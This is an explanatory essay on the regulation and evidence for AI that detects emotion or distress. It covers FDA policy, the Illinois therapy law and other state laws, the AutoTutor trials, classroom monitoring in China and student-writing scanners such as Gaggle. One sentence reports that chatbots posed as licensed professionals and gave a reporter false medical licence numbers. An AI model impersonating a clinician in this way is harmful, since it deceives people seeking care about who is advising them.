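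In January 2026 the FDA revised *General Wellness* (2026), its policy on low-risk wellness products. The policy covers two kinds of claim, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A developer can claim that a product improves general health, including stress management and sleep, without mentioning any disease. The developer can also say that a healthy lifestyle may help reduce the risk or impact of certain chronic conditions. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) quotes "Claims to promote relaxation or manage stress" as a permitted example.

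Imagine an app that turns a voice recording into a score. Its developer could advertise it in several ways, and the likely legal result depends on the words:

| Advertised purpose | Likely status |
|---|---|
| "Notices tension in your voice and suggests a breathing exercise" | Wellness product, if the risk is low |
| "Screens your voice for signs of depression" | Medical device |
| "Warns your therapist that your anxiety disorder is getting worse" | Medical device |

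The model and its errors could be the same in all three cases. A developer that removes the word "depression" from its website may avoid an FDA review without making the score more accurate, and a customer with depression may keep using the product as before.

Careful wording does not always keep a product outside FDA oversight, because the FDA can also infer the intended use from the product's design and distribution. If the company sold the "tension" app to psychiatric wards and sent alerts to nurses, the wellness label would be hard to defend. According to *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, by the law firm AGG, the things that can bring a product under FDA oversight include references to disease, time-critical use and functions that suggest clinical decision-making.

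According to Hogan Lovells, if a wellness app detects suicidal thinking so that it can direct users to help, that feature might suggest a medical purpose. A developer who wants to avoid regulation would then have a reason to leave out the safeguard. The FDA could remove much of that incentive by stating that showing a helpline number does not make an app a device, while keeping its authority over products that claim to predict suicide.

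According to AGG, makers of wellness products must still validate what the products report. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* describes a blood-pressure wristband that can count as a wellness product if its values are validated and its claims do not imply medical use. A developer can check blood pressure against a cuff, but there is no equivalent reference for tension in the voice, so a buyer should ask what the developer compared a voice-tension score with. State law may also restrict a product that the FDA does not, as Illinois law does.

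### What the FDA has done since

The FDA has still not authorised a generative AI device for any medical purpose, including mental health. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, none of them generative. Adam Moen, who tracks the subject for the app company veisund, reports 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list as of 4 September in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026).

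The FDA's briefing paper for the hearing makes the broader, doubtful claim that the agency has authorised no AI devices for mental health. The same paper counts autism as a mental illness, and Canvas Dx, an autism diagnosis aid, uses machine learning. Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, found six autism diagnosis aids on the FDA's list of AI devices, though that total presumably includes successive versions of the same products.

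Patients may nevertheless get generative AI therapy through a pilot programme called TEMPO, which covers depression among other conditions. The FDA lets selected companies offer devices it has not authorised to patients in a Medicare payment scheme, and the companies must provide data on how those patients fare. The FDA requires clinician-supervised outpatient care and excludes devices with potential for serious risk. According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, the FDA plans to admit up to ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, and patients must give enhanced consent.

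MedTech Dive reported that by August 2026 the pilot had four participants, two of them in mental health. Limbic, a London company, offers cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety or depression through phone calls with an AI voice agent, overseen by a clinician. Each session lasts 20 minutes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. SonderMind offers an app to use alongside therapy or medication, but not for people experiencing suicidality, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

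The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot. Clinical supervision fits the panel's advice to begin cautiously. But the data will be weaker than the panel wanted unless the companies add a suitable comparison group, because people often seek treatment when they feel worst and many would improve anyway. Most Medicare patients are over 65, so good results would provide little evidence about students.

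On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It proposes judging risk by how independently a function acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A distress score that a therapist reads after a session would rank low on independence, but could do great harm if it missed a suicide risk. An app that changes its treatment based on the same score could also do great harm, and would rank higher on independence.

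The FDA also suggested tighter controls on functions that patients use directly, because patients may be less able to spot mistakes, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That reasoning is sound for software that diagnoses an illness. When an app estimates what a patient feels, she may be best placed to notice an error, but only if the app shows her the estimate and lets her correct it.

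Because developers cannot test every output, the paper proposes assessing competence somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, with benchmarks as part of the evidence. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, the opposite of what Abrams asked for. That exchange is harder to justify for a device that could miss a suicidal crisis, because such a failure is neither quick to notice nor easy to reverse.

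The paper does not change policy. The FDA received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two measures of risk but warned that a badly calibrated system could delay patients' access to useful tools (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Groups representing healthcare providers wanted developers to be responsible for safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

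Guidance specific to mental health is further off. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatment in its "under construction" list, below the two lists of planned publications. The FDA had not published it when that fiscal year ended on 30 September. The proposed title covers only treatment devices, so the guidance may not apply to a product that measures distress and leaves treatment to a clinician.

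## The Illinois ban on detecting emotions in therapy, and what clinicians say

Illinois forbids therapists to use AI that measures a client's distress, even if the therapist makes every decision about treatment. The rule is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which the governor signed on 1 August 2025 and which took effect immediately. The Act is best known for banning AI therapists. Mario Treto, who heads the department that enforces the Act, said people deserved care from "real, qualified professionals" and not from computer programs, according to Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*.

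### What the Act bans and allows

A licensed professional may not allow AI to do any of these things:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate with clients therapeutically
- generate recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval
- "detect emotions or mental states"

The ban on treatment plans drafted by software has an exception for plans that the therapist reviews, but the ban on detecting emotions has none. A therapist may therefore approve a software-drafted plan for treating depression, but she may not use software to detect whether a client sounds depressed, even if she carefully checks the result.

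The Act does not define "detect", "emotions" or "mental states". *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (2025) points out that the Act takes its definition of AI from the state's Human Rights Act. That definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction, so it would include a small statistical model that scores a voice.

With note-taking software, it is hard to draw the line between keeping notes and detecting emotions. Software that records that a client said she was sad is probably only keeping notes, which the Act allows, but it has detected an emotion if it adds that she sounded anxious.

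Therapists may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, without asking the client. They may also use it for what the Act calls supplementary support, which includes writing therapy notes and analysing anonymised data to track progress. If they record or transcribe sessions for this, they must first tell the client in writing that they will use AI and for what purpose, and get written consent that the client can withdraw. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The ban on detecting emotions applies even if the client consents.

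The department can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. No fine under the Act appears to be public, so the meaning of "detect" remains untested.

### Whether a validated device could escape

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. It has no exception for devices that the FDA has authorised. A psychologist who used an AI test for depression on a client's voice would break the law even if the test were perfectly accurate.

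The Illinois Act defines licensed professionals to include psychologists, social workers, counsellors and psychiatric nurses, but not physicians. Its four bans therefore do not cover family doctors, who are the main intended users of Kintsugi's voice test, or paediatricians who use Canvas Dx.

However, another clause allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, which the Act defines to include diagnosis. Read literally, the clause would stop psychiatrists from treating patients. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, and ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, has asked it to clarify that physicians may provide therapy.

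The ban on detecting emotions also does not cover companies that sell mood-reading apps to the public, as long as they do not offer therapy. A therapist may not use even a tested app with a client, although the client can buy an untested one and use it alone.

An Illinois bill, HB 5003, would lift the bans until 2030 for approved clinical research at academic medical centres. Licensed professionals would remain responsible for participants' care. The AI systems would also have to monitor for crises in real time, which is hard to do without detecting mental states. The bill returned to the House Rules Committee on 27 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *AI-Assisted Therapy Research* (2026). A return to that committee usually means a bill has missed a deadline.

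Without such an exemption, research in Illinois is difficult. In a silent trial, researchers record a product's outputs but don't show them to anyone who could act on them. Even this could put a therapist in breach, because the Act bans the detection itself, not just the use of the results.

ATA Action supported the bill but objected that patients could use software during its development and then lose access once the FDA cleared it. It asked Illinois to exempt all AI tools that the FDA has authorised. It also offered a narrower amendment that would let therapists use cleared products to communicate with clients but keep the ban on detecting emotions. The objection about losing access is sound, though ATA Action's members include companies that make such products.

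### Other states

Nevada and Utah passed laws slightly earlier in 2025, summarised in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026). Nevada bars companies from presenting an AI as a therapist or offering one "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care. Its clinicians may not use AI in direct care, and its schools may not use AI as a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. Fines reach $15,000. Utah allows mental health chatbots, but they must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell what users type or use it to target advertising. Fines there reach $2,500. On Moen's account, neither law mentions detecting emotions, although Nevada's ban on AI in direct care might cover a live distress score during a session.

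According to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), seven states had banned these chatbots by November 2026: Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. States passed the newer laws despite President Trump's warning not to regulate AI, described in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026).

Some of these states started from the Illinois text but left out the clause on emotions. In Rhode Island, the House version of the *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) contained the clause, but the amended Senate bill does not. An earlier Vermont bill, *H.644* (2026), restricted "detecting or interpreting emotions or mental states", but the law the governor signed in June, *No. 156* (2026), has no such wording. Maine's *LD 2082* (2026) copied the other three Illinois bans and omitted this one from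 the start.

| State | Ban on detecting emotions | Medical devices | Approved research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes | No exception | No exception |
| Maine (bill as introduced) | No | Exempt if a federal Medicare or Medicaid programme authorises or pays for them | Exempt |
| Rhode Island (amended bill) | No | Exempt if the FDA has cleared them | Exempt |
| Vermont | No | Allowed if the FDA has authorised them and a professional prescribes or recommends them | Exempt |

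Maine's exception could cover products that the FDA has not authorised, such as those in the TEMPO pilot, which serves Medicare patients. Therapists in Rhode Island may want to check when their law starts. The bill takes effect on passage, which was in June 2026, but *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives the date as 1 January 2027.

California nearly adopted a different rule in SB 903, which would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The legislature passed the bill by votes of 74 to 1 and 40 to 0, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, as LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) shows. Separating scoring from interpretation works well for questionnaires, because anyone can check the sum of nine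 answers, but less well for voice analysis, where turning a recording into a distress score is already an interpretation.

In the best-known lawsuit in this area, Pennsylvania sued the role-playing site Character.AI in May 2026 over chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. Chatbots on five other sites also gave a reporter false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers, according to *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026).

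### What clinicians hope for and fear

Clinicians' organisations are divided. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the Illinois Act, and a California association of marriage and family therapists was behind SB 903, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 903* (2026). Two national bodies lean towards allowing AI with conditions, though neither position endorses emotion sensing. The American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance tells psychologists to obtain informed consent, consider bias and accuracy, and keep responsibility for final decisions. The American Psychiatric Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that software should support a psychiatrist's judgement and not replace it.

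Surveys of clinicians have mostly asked about AI in general, so they are weak evidence about demand for emotion-sensing products. A therapist who uses AI to write emails may still refuse to let it read her clients' faces. In the American Psychological Association's 2025 survey of 1,742 psychologists, 56% had used AI for work in the past year, up from 29% a year earlier. They mostly used it for tasks such as writing emails, and about two-thirds worried about data breaches. In a survey of 791 psychiatrists in 22 countries, published in 2020, only 17% thought AI was likely to replace clinicians in providing empathetic care.

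These products appeal mainly because a therapist may see a client for only one hour a week, and a sensor could track the client between sessions or detect distress that the therapist missed. But a therapist can also send a short questionnaire between sessions. Trials of regular progress questionnaires have found small average benefits when therapists see the results, so a sensor needs to work better than a questionnaire, or as well with less effort from the client.

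An emotion sensor could easily create more work for the therapist. Suppose she has 25 clients, each with a sensor that gives one reading a day, and that clients are in serious distress on 5% of days. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the sensors would send her about 24 alerts a week, of which 17 would be false. She would have to decide after each alert whether to phone the client, and she might eventually stop looking at them.

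A low score could also do harm by anchoring the therapist's judgement, so that she starts from the score and adjusts too little. If the screen shows low distress, she may not ask the follow-up question that would have revealed a suicide plan. Researchers could measure this by having some therapists record their judgement before seeing the score and others afterwards. Family Service of Rhode Island, a care provider that supported that state's law, warned of "over-dependence on AI" in testimony quoted by the Rhode Island General Assembly.

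Therapists also have reason to worry about liability. Illinois makes them fully responsible for the outputs of the AI they use, although few could inspect the model. Rhode Island's amended bill holds them responsible for clinical judgement and reasonable oversight but not for "vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs". The Rhode Island approach is fairer to therapists, but it protects patients only if someone else is held responsible for a faulty model.

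### Patients' views and inventors' promises

Patients see benefits and risks in the same features. *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare* (Roemmich et al., 2024) analysed written answers from 395 US adults. Some respondents thought the technology could improve diagnosis, help people disclose problems or identify someone at risk of self-harm. Others expected wrong or biased diagnoses, misuse of the results, and less say in their own care. The respondents were imagining a product, and patients who had used one for several months might judge it differently.

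Inventors often present relying less on the patient's account as an advantage. In *Patent Applications as Glimpses into the Sociotechnical Imaginary*, Karizat, Vinson and colleagues (2024) examined 58 US patent applications for products that monitor emotions or mental health, selected from an initial 1,163. Applicants commonly described sensor data as more objective than what patients report. One promised to remove the "involuntary but inevitable bias" of patients' recollections, and another called their method "human-independent".

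Memory is a real problem, but El-Tawil and colleagues' voice model matched speakers' own ratings so poorly that a developer cannot assume a sensor is right when it contradicts the patient. A better idea, from one application in the collection, is to combine patients' own ratings with phone data for a short period to fit the model to each person.

Patent applications are evidence of what inventors think will sell. Patent law does not require inventors to prove that such products work, and many applications never lead to products. Karizat and colleagues argue that the applications portray people with mental illness as unpredictable and in need of surveillance. They describe this part of their work as ethical speculation, so it identifies possible harms without showing how often they occur. They also cite earlier research in which people found emotion AI invasive and reported fear and helplessness.

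### Evidence that could change a supporter's mind

Illinois legislators mainly argued for the Act by warning about impostors. In Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez backs AI healthcare reform bill* (2025), Representative Hernandez compared AI therapy to a chatbot imitating a real doctor. That is a good argument against an unlicensed chatbot, but it does not explain why a licensed therapist should be barred from using a measuring tool. Supporters of the ban need other reasons for that restriction, and evidence could answer some of them.

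If a clinician doubts that the products can tell what clients feel, a developer could compare their outputs with clients' own reports during real therapy. If she fears that therapists will rely too much on the scores, researchers could randomly assign therapists to work with or without them, then compare clients' symptoms, missed crises and trust in the therapist. A third group using a short questionnaire would show whether the sensor adds anything beyond asking clients how they feel.

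FDA authorisation alone should not satisfy her, because the agency does not always require evidence that a device helps patients, as with autism diagnosis aids. The exceptions in Vermont and Rhode Island could therefore allow a device that is accurate but does not help patients.

Some objections to emotion sensing in therapy do not depend on how accurate it is. Amy Kuhn, who sponsored Maine's law, argued that AI should not replace tasks that depend on a professional's training and judgement, the Sun Journal reported. A supporter may also believe that a client is entitled to keep a feeling to herself until she chooses to talk about it, an objection that a more accurate sensor would strengthen.

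A common proposal is to let clients decide whether a therapist can use emotion detection, as Illinois already does for AI transcription of sessions. But an emotion score may reveal more than a transcript, including feelings the client chose not to share. Patients can also find it hard to refuse, so researchers would need to check whether clients who decline get the same care and feel able to decline again.

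Illinois has good reason to keep voice and face readings out of routine therapy, because developers have not yet shown that these readings help clients. But it should allow research that could show whether they do. The law's phrase "mental states" is too broad. It could stop a therapist from using software that flags a suicidal message sent between sessions, even though she could read the message and judge for herself. Illinois could permit alerts that a therapist can check against the client's words while still banning inferences from a face or voice.

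## Emotion sensing during lessons: AutoTutor and the Hangzhou cameras

Illinois law keeps emotion detection out of therapy sessions but does not cover lessons. Researchers have been building tutoring software that responds to students' feelings since the 2000s, and some Chinese schools have since pointed cameras at whole classes. The technology overlaps a good deal, but the tutor uses an emotion reading to choose its next reply to one student, while other people may see the readings from a classroom.

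### How the Affective AutoTutor works

AutoTutor, developed at the University of Memphis, teaches computer literacy, physics and critical thinking through conversation. It asks a hard question, such as how a computer loads its operating system at start-up, and the student usually replies with a sentence or two at most. The software compares the reply with the expected answer, then gives feedback, hints and prompts. Working through a single question can take about 100 conversational turns.

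The researchers first had to find out which feelings mattered. Across five studies of students using AutoTutor, engagement made up 24% of observations, boredom 18%, confusion 17% and frustration 13%. Delight and surprise were rare, as were most of the classic emotions that face-reading software usually looks for.

The affective version therefore classified students as bored, confused, frustrated or neutral. It used the conversation, the student's face and the student's posture. Each channel produced its own estimate, and the software combined them in a weighted vote. A channel that had detected boredom well in earlier tests counted for more when it indicated boredom. Related states also raised each other's totals, and unrelated states lowered them. Signs of confusion, for example, made frustration more likely to be chosen. The result was correct about half the time, compared with 25% for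 guessing.

The response rules used the student's current emotional state, the software's confidence in that classification, the student's previous state, her overall performance and the quality of her latest answer. If a student who had been doing well gave a poor answer, and the software classified her as bored now and frustrated before, it might reply "Maybe this topic is getting old" and offer to help her finish. An animated face and a synthetic voice matched the mood of the reply. The replies attributed difficulty to the material or the tutor, never to the student.

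The emotional reading changed only the encouragement around the hints, so a student whose emotion was misread still got the same hints, along with a misplaced sentence of sympathy.

### An average that hid two groups

D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, in *I Feel Your Pain*, a 2014 review, describe the main test, from 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 84 students to the affective tutor or the original one for two 30-minute sessions on different topics. They measured learning as a share of what the student still had to learn:

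gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

In the second session, students who started with little knowledge learned 0.71 standard deviations more from the affective tutor than from the original tutor. They also did better on related topics that the tutor had not covered. They had gained nothing extra in the first session. The more knowledgeable students never benefited, and in the first session they learned less than they would have from the original tutor.

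*Towards an Optimal Affect-Sensitive Instructional System of Cognitive Skills* (Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues, 2012) reports, however, that on average the affective tutor was significantly worse in the first session and slightly, but not significantly, better in the second. A school that saw only those averages would conclude that the emotional support was useless. It would miss the students who gained and, more seriously, the ones who lost. If half a class gains 0.7 standard deviations and the other half loses 0.5, the average gain is only 0.1.

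The subgroup results also need caution. The researchers split the students at the median, leaving only about 21 in each group being compared, so the true advantage for less knowledgeable students could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3. Testing two groups in two sessions also gives four chances for a result to look impressive by luck. The result justifies a larger trial that names this subgroup in advance, but it is not enough for a vendor to fairly advertise the tutor to struggling students.

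The experiment also did not show that detecting emotions was what helped, because the original tutor offered no sympathy at all. Sympathy at random moments might have worked just as well. The developers of another tutor, UNC-ITSPOKE, tested for this with a system that teaches physics aloud and gives extra explanation when a student answers correctly but sounds unsure. They assigned 72 students to get the extra explanation when they sounded unsure, at random moments, or never. The first group learned slightly more, but the difference was not significant. D'Mello and colleagues attributed much of the lack of a clear benefit to errors in detecting uncertainty.

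Developers also can't easily predict which students will benefit. GazeTutor used an eye tracker to detect when students looked away, told them to pay attention and repeated what they had missed. In a trial with 48 students, scores on the harder questions rose overall. The gains were largest for students with high scholastic aptitude, while those with low aptitude did somewhat worse, roughly the reverse of the AutoTutor pattern. D'Mello and colleagues found that the effects of such strategies almost always varied with the student or the task. Developers should therefore plan from the start to report results separately for weaker and stronger students.

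### Detectors that need no camera

Some detectors use only the software's log of a pupil's actions, such as pauses, repeated errors, requests for hints and bursts of quick guessing. To collect training data, observers sit in the classroom and watch one pupil at a time, in a fixed order, for up to 20 seconds each, noting the first clear emotional state they see. Researchers then match these notes to the log, train a model on data from most of the pupils and test it on the rest.

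The reference standard is therefore an observer's judgement, and the detectors' agreement with it is usually modest. Modest agreement can be enough for comparing lessons, because errors about individual pupils partly cancel out. *Boredom Across Activities, and Across the Year, within Reasoning Mind* applied such detectors to a mathematics course for elementary and middle schools to find out when pupils got bored.

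Findings of this kind can also correct the rules a tutor follows. *Towards an Understanding of Affect and Knowledge*, which applied log-based detectors to a large dataset from a tutoring system, found boredom more common on material that pupils knew poorly. This contradicts a popular theory that people get bored when work is too easy. Frustration was common on both very difficult and very easy material. A tutor that responded to boredom by making the work harder would often be making a mistake, even if it had detected the boredom correctly.

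In 2014, Jaclyn Ocumpaugh and colleagues tested whether such detectors work in new schools. They used data from urban, suburban and rural pupils in the northeastern United States who all used the same mathematics software. Detectors trained mainly on one of these populations did not generalize to the others, while detectors trained on all three did better. A developer who sells to a new district should therefore send observers there first.

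Logs are less intrusive than cameras because the software records no faces or voices. However, while a pupil can see a camera, she can't know that the software is using her pauses to score her boredom unless someone tells her.

### The cameras in Hangzhou

In May 2018, Reuters' *AI cameras in Chinese school detect sleepy students* described a "smart classroom behaviour management system" at Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School in eastern China. Louise Moon of the South China Morning Post reported three cameras above the blackboard. Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, supplied the system.

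Sixth Tone's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019) gives the fullest account. The software classified students' behaviour as reading, writing, listening, standing up, raising a hand or lying on the desk. It classified their facial expressions as neutral, happy, sad, disappointed, angry, scared or surprised. A technician from a rival company said it scanned the room every 30 seconds, or 80 times in a 40-minute lesson.

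That list of expressions omits boredom and confusion, which are common during learning. The expressions it does include can also mislead. Whitehill and colleagues had 66 people practise puzzle games and found that those who smiled less learned more, with a correlation of about −0.34. They pointed to other research in which people often smiled when frustrated. A system that treated a happy face as a good sign could therefore rank students who learned less above those who learned more.

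Still images can show how engaged someone looks. Whitehill and colleagues cut ten-second clips into single frames, shuffled them, and had coders rate only how engaged the person looked. The frame ratings, averaged for each clip, agreed well with ratings of the whole clips.

In Hangzhou, each student's score appeared on a screen on the classroom wall. A large screen in the hallway showed each class's attention level, so the whole school could compare classes. The software would also prompt the teacher to admonish very inattentive or sleepy students, and the data could be used to evaluate teachers, according to Radio Free Asia's *High School Students in Eastern China to Get Facial Monitoring in Class*. The principal compared the system to giving teachers an assistant. The school did not ask the students for consent.

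The vice principal told Sixth Tone that by early 2019 the school had stopped scoring expressions and was marking students down only for lying on the desk. This was an improvement because posture is visible, but its meaning can still be unclear. He Shanyun, an education researcher at Zhejiang University, gave the example of a student who has his head down because he is looking for a pen.

A small error rate also produces many false marks. Eighty scans of 30 students make 2,400 readings per lesson, so if 1% wrongly show someone lying down, the system records 24 false marks. Random mistakes would spread fairly evenly across the class over a term, but a short-sighted boy who writes with his nose close to the paper would be wrongly marked in every lesson, and a public ranking would put him near the bottom.

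At a school in Beijing, Sixth Tone found a competing system, made by Hanwang, that scanned once a second. Most students did not know what it was for. A teacher explained that the school wanted to avoid obstruction from reluctant students and parents. The principal, who had let a former pupil install it for free, doubted that a teacher needed AI to notice a sleeping student.

### The headbands in Jinhua

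In September 2019, Xiaoshun Central Primary School in Jinhua, in the same province, started using headbands made by BrainCo, Sixth Tone reported. A former pupil who had invested in BrainCo donated them. The headband measured electrical signals from the brain, and software turned these into an attention score, according to Zhuang Pinghui of the South China Morning Post. Electrodes on the forehead also pick up blinks and muscle movements, so fidgeting can change the reading.

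Accounts conflict over who could see the scores. The South China Morning Post reported BrainCo's statement during the controversy that teachers had no access to individual pupils' data, but the newspaper had earlier described software that let teachers monitor each student. Even without access to the data, everyone in the room could see a light on the front of each headband, which glowed blue for relaxed, yellow for focused and red for very focused.

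BrainCo said the children wore the headbands for only half an hour, twice a week, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese parents stop school from using brain-monitoring headbands on their kids*, which attributes the trial's end to parents' worries about privacy and well-being. An education official told The Beijing News that the school had suspended the headbands even though parents and teachers liked them. *School stops using brain monitors for students* (Ma, 2019) reports that the local education authorities halted their use. By every account, the trial stopped within days of a critical report in The Wall Street Journal, and nobody seems to have stopped it because a test showed the attention scores were wrong.

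### How students behave when they are watched

One student in Hangzhou told Sixth Tone that the system had left his classmates "crushed". They did not dare to nap or even yawn, so they concentrated on staying awake during lessons and slept at their desks through the breaks. Another said she felt shocked and scared when the teacher demonstrated the cameras. A pupil quoted by Moon no longer dared to let his mind wander. A few interviews with teenagers at one school cannot show how common such reactions are, but students who react this way could get higher attention scores without learning more.

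Acting attentive also makes the measurement less accurate. A raised head is a fair sign of attention while students have no reason to fake it. Once a low score has consequences, tired students hold their heads up too, and the software can no longer distinguish them from interested ones. A silent trial gives students no reason to pretend, so it will tend to overstate how well the product works after launch. The developer has to test the product again with students who know that the scores matter.

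Zhang Haopeng, a manager at Hanwang, was not worried by this. He told Sixth Tone that he would respect anyone who could pretend to listen for eight hours a day, and that pretending might become a habit. Perhaps it would, but a habit of sitting up straight does little good if the student is thinking about her posture instead of the lesson.

Older research gives some reason to expect that being watched makes students do worse at difficult work. Charles Bond and Linda Titus pooled 241 studies in 1983 and found that the presence of other people made participants faster at simple tasks but slower and less accurate at complex ones. The effects were small, and the observers were people in the room. A camera that scores every student might have a weaker or stronger effect.

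Students may also ask fewer questions if they think the software will log their confusion, or keep their microphones off if it analyses their voices. A school could test this by telling all its classes about the system, switching it on in a random half of them, and counting the questions students ask. It could also compare the two groups' anxiety, using an anonymous survey, and their scores on an ordinary test of the material.

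### Classroom monitoring in 2026

A law professor told Sixth Tone in 2019 that China had no law regulating facial recognition or biometric data. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, now treats biometric data as sensitive and requires a parent's consent for children under 14. Since June 2025, separate rules have required anyone using facial recognition to have a specific purpose and show that it is necessary. None of these rules specifically bans software that infers emotion or attention in a classroom. The professor also doubted that parents would risk a child's future by opposing the school.

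Four years after the halt in Jinhua, BrainCo was chosen to supply headbands to schoolchildren in Ningxia, in northwestern China. Hunterbrook, a news outlet linked to an investment fund, uncovered the contract.

The European Union has banned most emotion inference in education since February 2025. The United States has no comparable national ban, and EdTech Magazine's *AI as an Extra Set of Eyes* (2026) recommends that American schools use AI observation, combined with a teacher's judgement, to support students.

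### A study that reports better grades

Schools considering such products will find studies that report large benefits. In *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments*, Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora (2025) added emotion detection to Moodle, a widely used coursework platform, at a university in Ecuador. The system analysed the faces, voices and writing of 150 consenting students. Each student's device trained the model on its own data and sent only the changes to the model to a central server, a method called federated learning, so the recordings stayed on the device. Students received encouraging messages, and teachers saw class summaries.

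Average engagement, based on forum activity, assignments submitted and requests for feedback, rose from 67.5% to 77.6%. The average grade rose from 71.2% to 79.7%. The abstract reports these gains as 15% and 12%, which are relative increases.

Gutiérrez and colleagues chose the 150 students at random from a faculty of about 650, but they compared one semester with another and had no control group. The later semester may have had easier exams or different courses. Teachers also said the stress reports helped them adjust workloads around midterms, and a lighter workload could raise grades even if the reports were wrong.

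The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown causation and that they ran no tests of statistical significance. Such tests would not help much. Grades had a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a rise of 8.5 points is far too large to be chance, even if it came only from the 58 students in the usability evaluation. But something other than the emotion detection may have caused the rise.

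The reference standard is also weak. Two educational psychologists reviewed 120 classifications made from text and agreed with about 85% of the happiness classifications but only 70% to 73% of those for frustration and anxiety. The study does not report checking the classifications against what the students said they felt. The system also used later changes in participation or grades to check its own predictions, so the finding that "motivated" students participated more is not independent evidence that it detected motivation.

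The study does show that such software can run on students' own devices during a real course. Students and teachers who rated its usability gave it 81 out of 100. To find out whether detecting emotions improves grades, Gutiérrez and colleagues could randomly assign some courses to the full system and others to a version that bases the same messages and workload advice on a two-question survey. Examiners would not know which version each course used.

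*Design of interactive feedback system for university online education classroom* (Jie and Li, 2026) reports 93.3% accuracy in recognising emotions, three times as much interaction between students and a 10% improvement in performance. Here too, a buyer should ask how Jie and Li decided which students used the system, and who determined what those students were feeling.

### A hint, an alert or a record

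The evidence a school needs depends heavily on where the score goes.

| Destination | What a wrong score can do | Evidence needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor's next reply | Irritate or distract one student | A randomised trial against the same replies given at random, with separate results for weaker and stronger students |
| The teacher, during the lesson | Single out one student and overlook another | Accuracy for individual students in that school, and a trial showing that alerts help teachers reach students they would have missed |
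| A record that others read later | Lower expectations, or lead to punishment | All of the above, plus similar error rates across groups and a working way to challenge an entry |

Tutoring software can be useful despite poor accuracy, as long as its errors don't build up. AutoTutor misread students' emotions about half the time and may still have helped some of them, because a wrong reply was over in seconds. But software that keeps mistaking a girl's look of concentration for confusion might give her easier work all year, so the developer should track how each student's path through the lessons changes over time.

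Alerts to a teacher need more accuracy, but the teacher can check them immediately by walking over and asking the student, which a therapist reading scores after a session can't do. Suppose 3 students in a class of 30 are confused, and the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It will flag about five students, roughly half of them wrongly. This works if the teacher treats a flag as a reason to check, but fails if the alert comes with an instruction to admonish the student, as in Hangzhou.

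Once a score enters a record, nobody can check it in this way, because the feeling has passed and the people who read the score later were not in the room. One of the students in Beijing feared that his scores would affect his chances of getting into the school he wanted. None of the studies described here comes close to justifying the use of these scores in admissions. A school that wants the readings only to help during a lesson can delete them when the lesson ends.

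## Software that watches students' writing for distress

Thousands of American school districts run software that looks for suicide risk in what students write on their school accounts. The software has to save what it finds, because someone must read the message before deciding whom to call, whereas a school can delete a reading of boredom when the lesson ends. One product, Gaggle, covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 districts, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press. Gaggle and its rival GoGuardian Beacon scan typed text, which European law does not count as biometric data, so Europe's ban on inferring emotions in schools would not cover them.

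### From a match to a phone call

Gaggle scans what students write or search for on school laptops at any hour, and on their own devices when they log in to a school account. When its algorithm finds possible signs of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to a reviewer at the company. If the reviewer thinks it may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, by telephone if the danger seems imminent. If nobody answers, the company may ask the police to check on the student. Otherwise the school decides what to do. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases.

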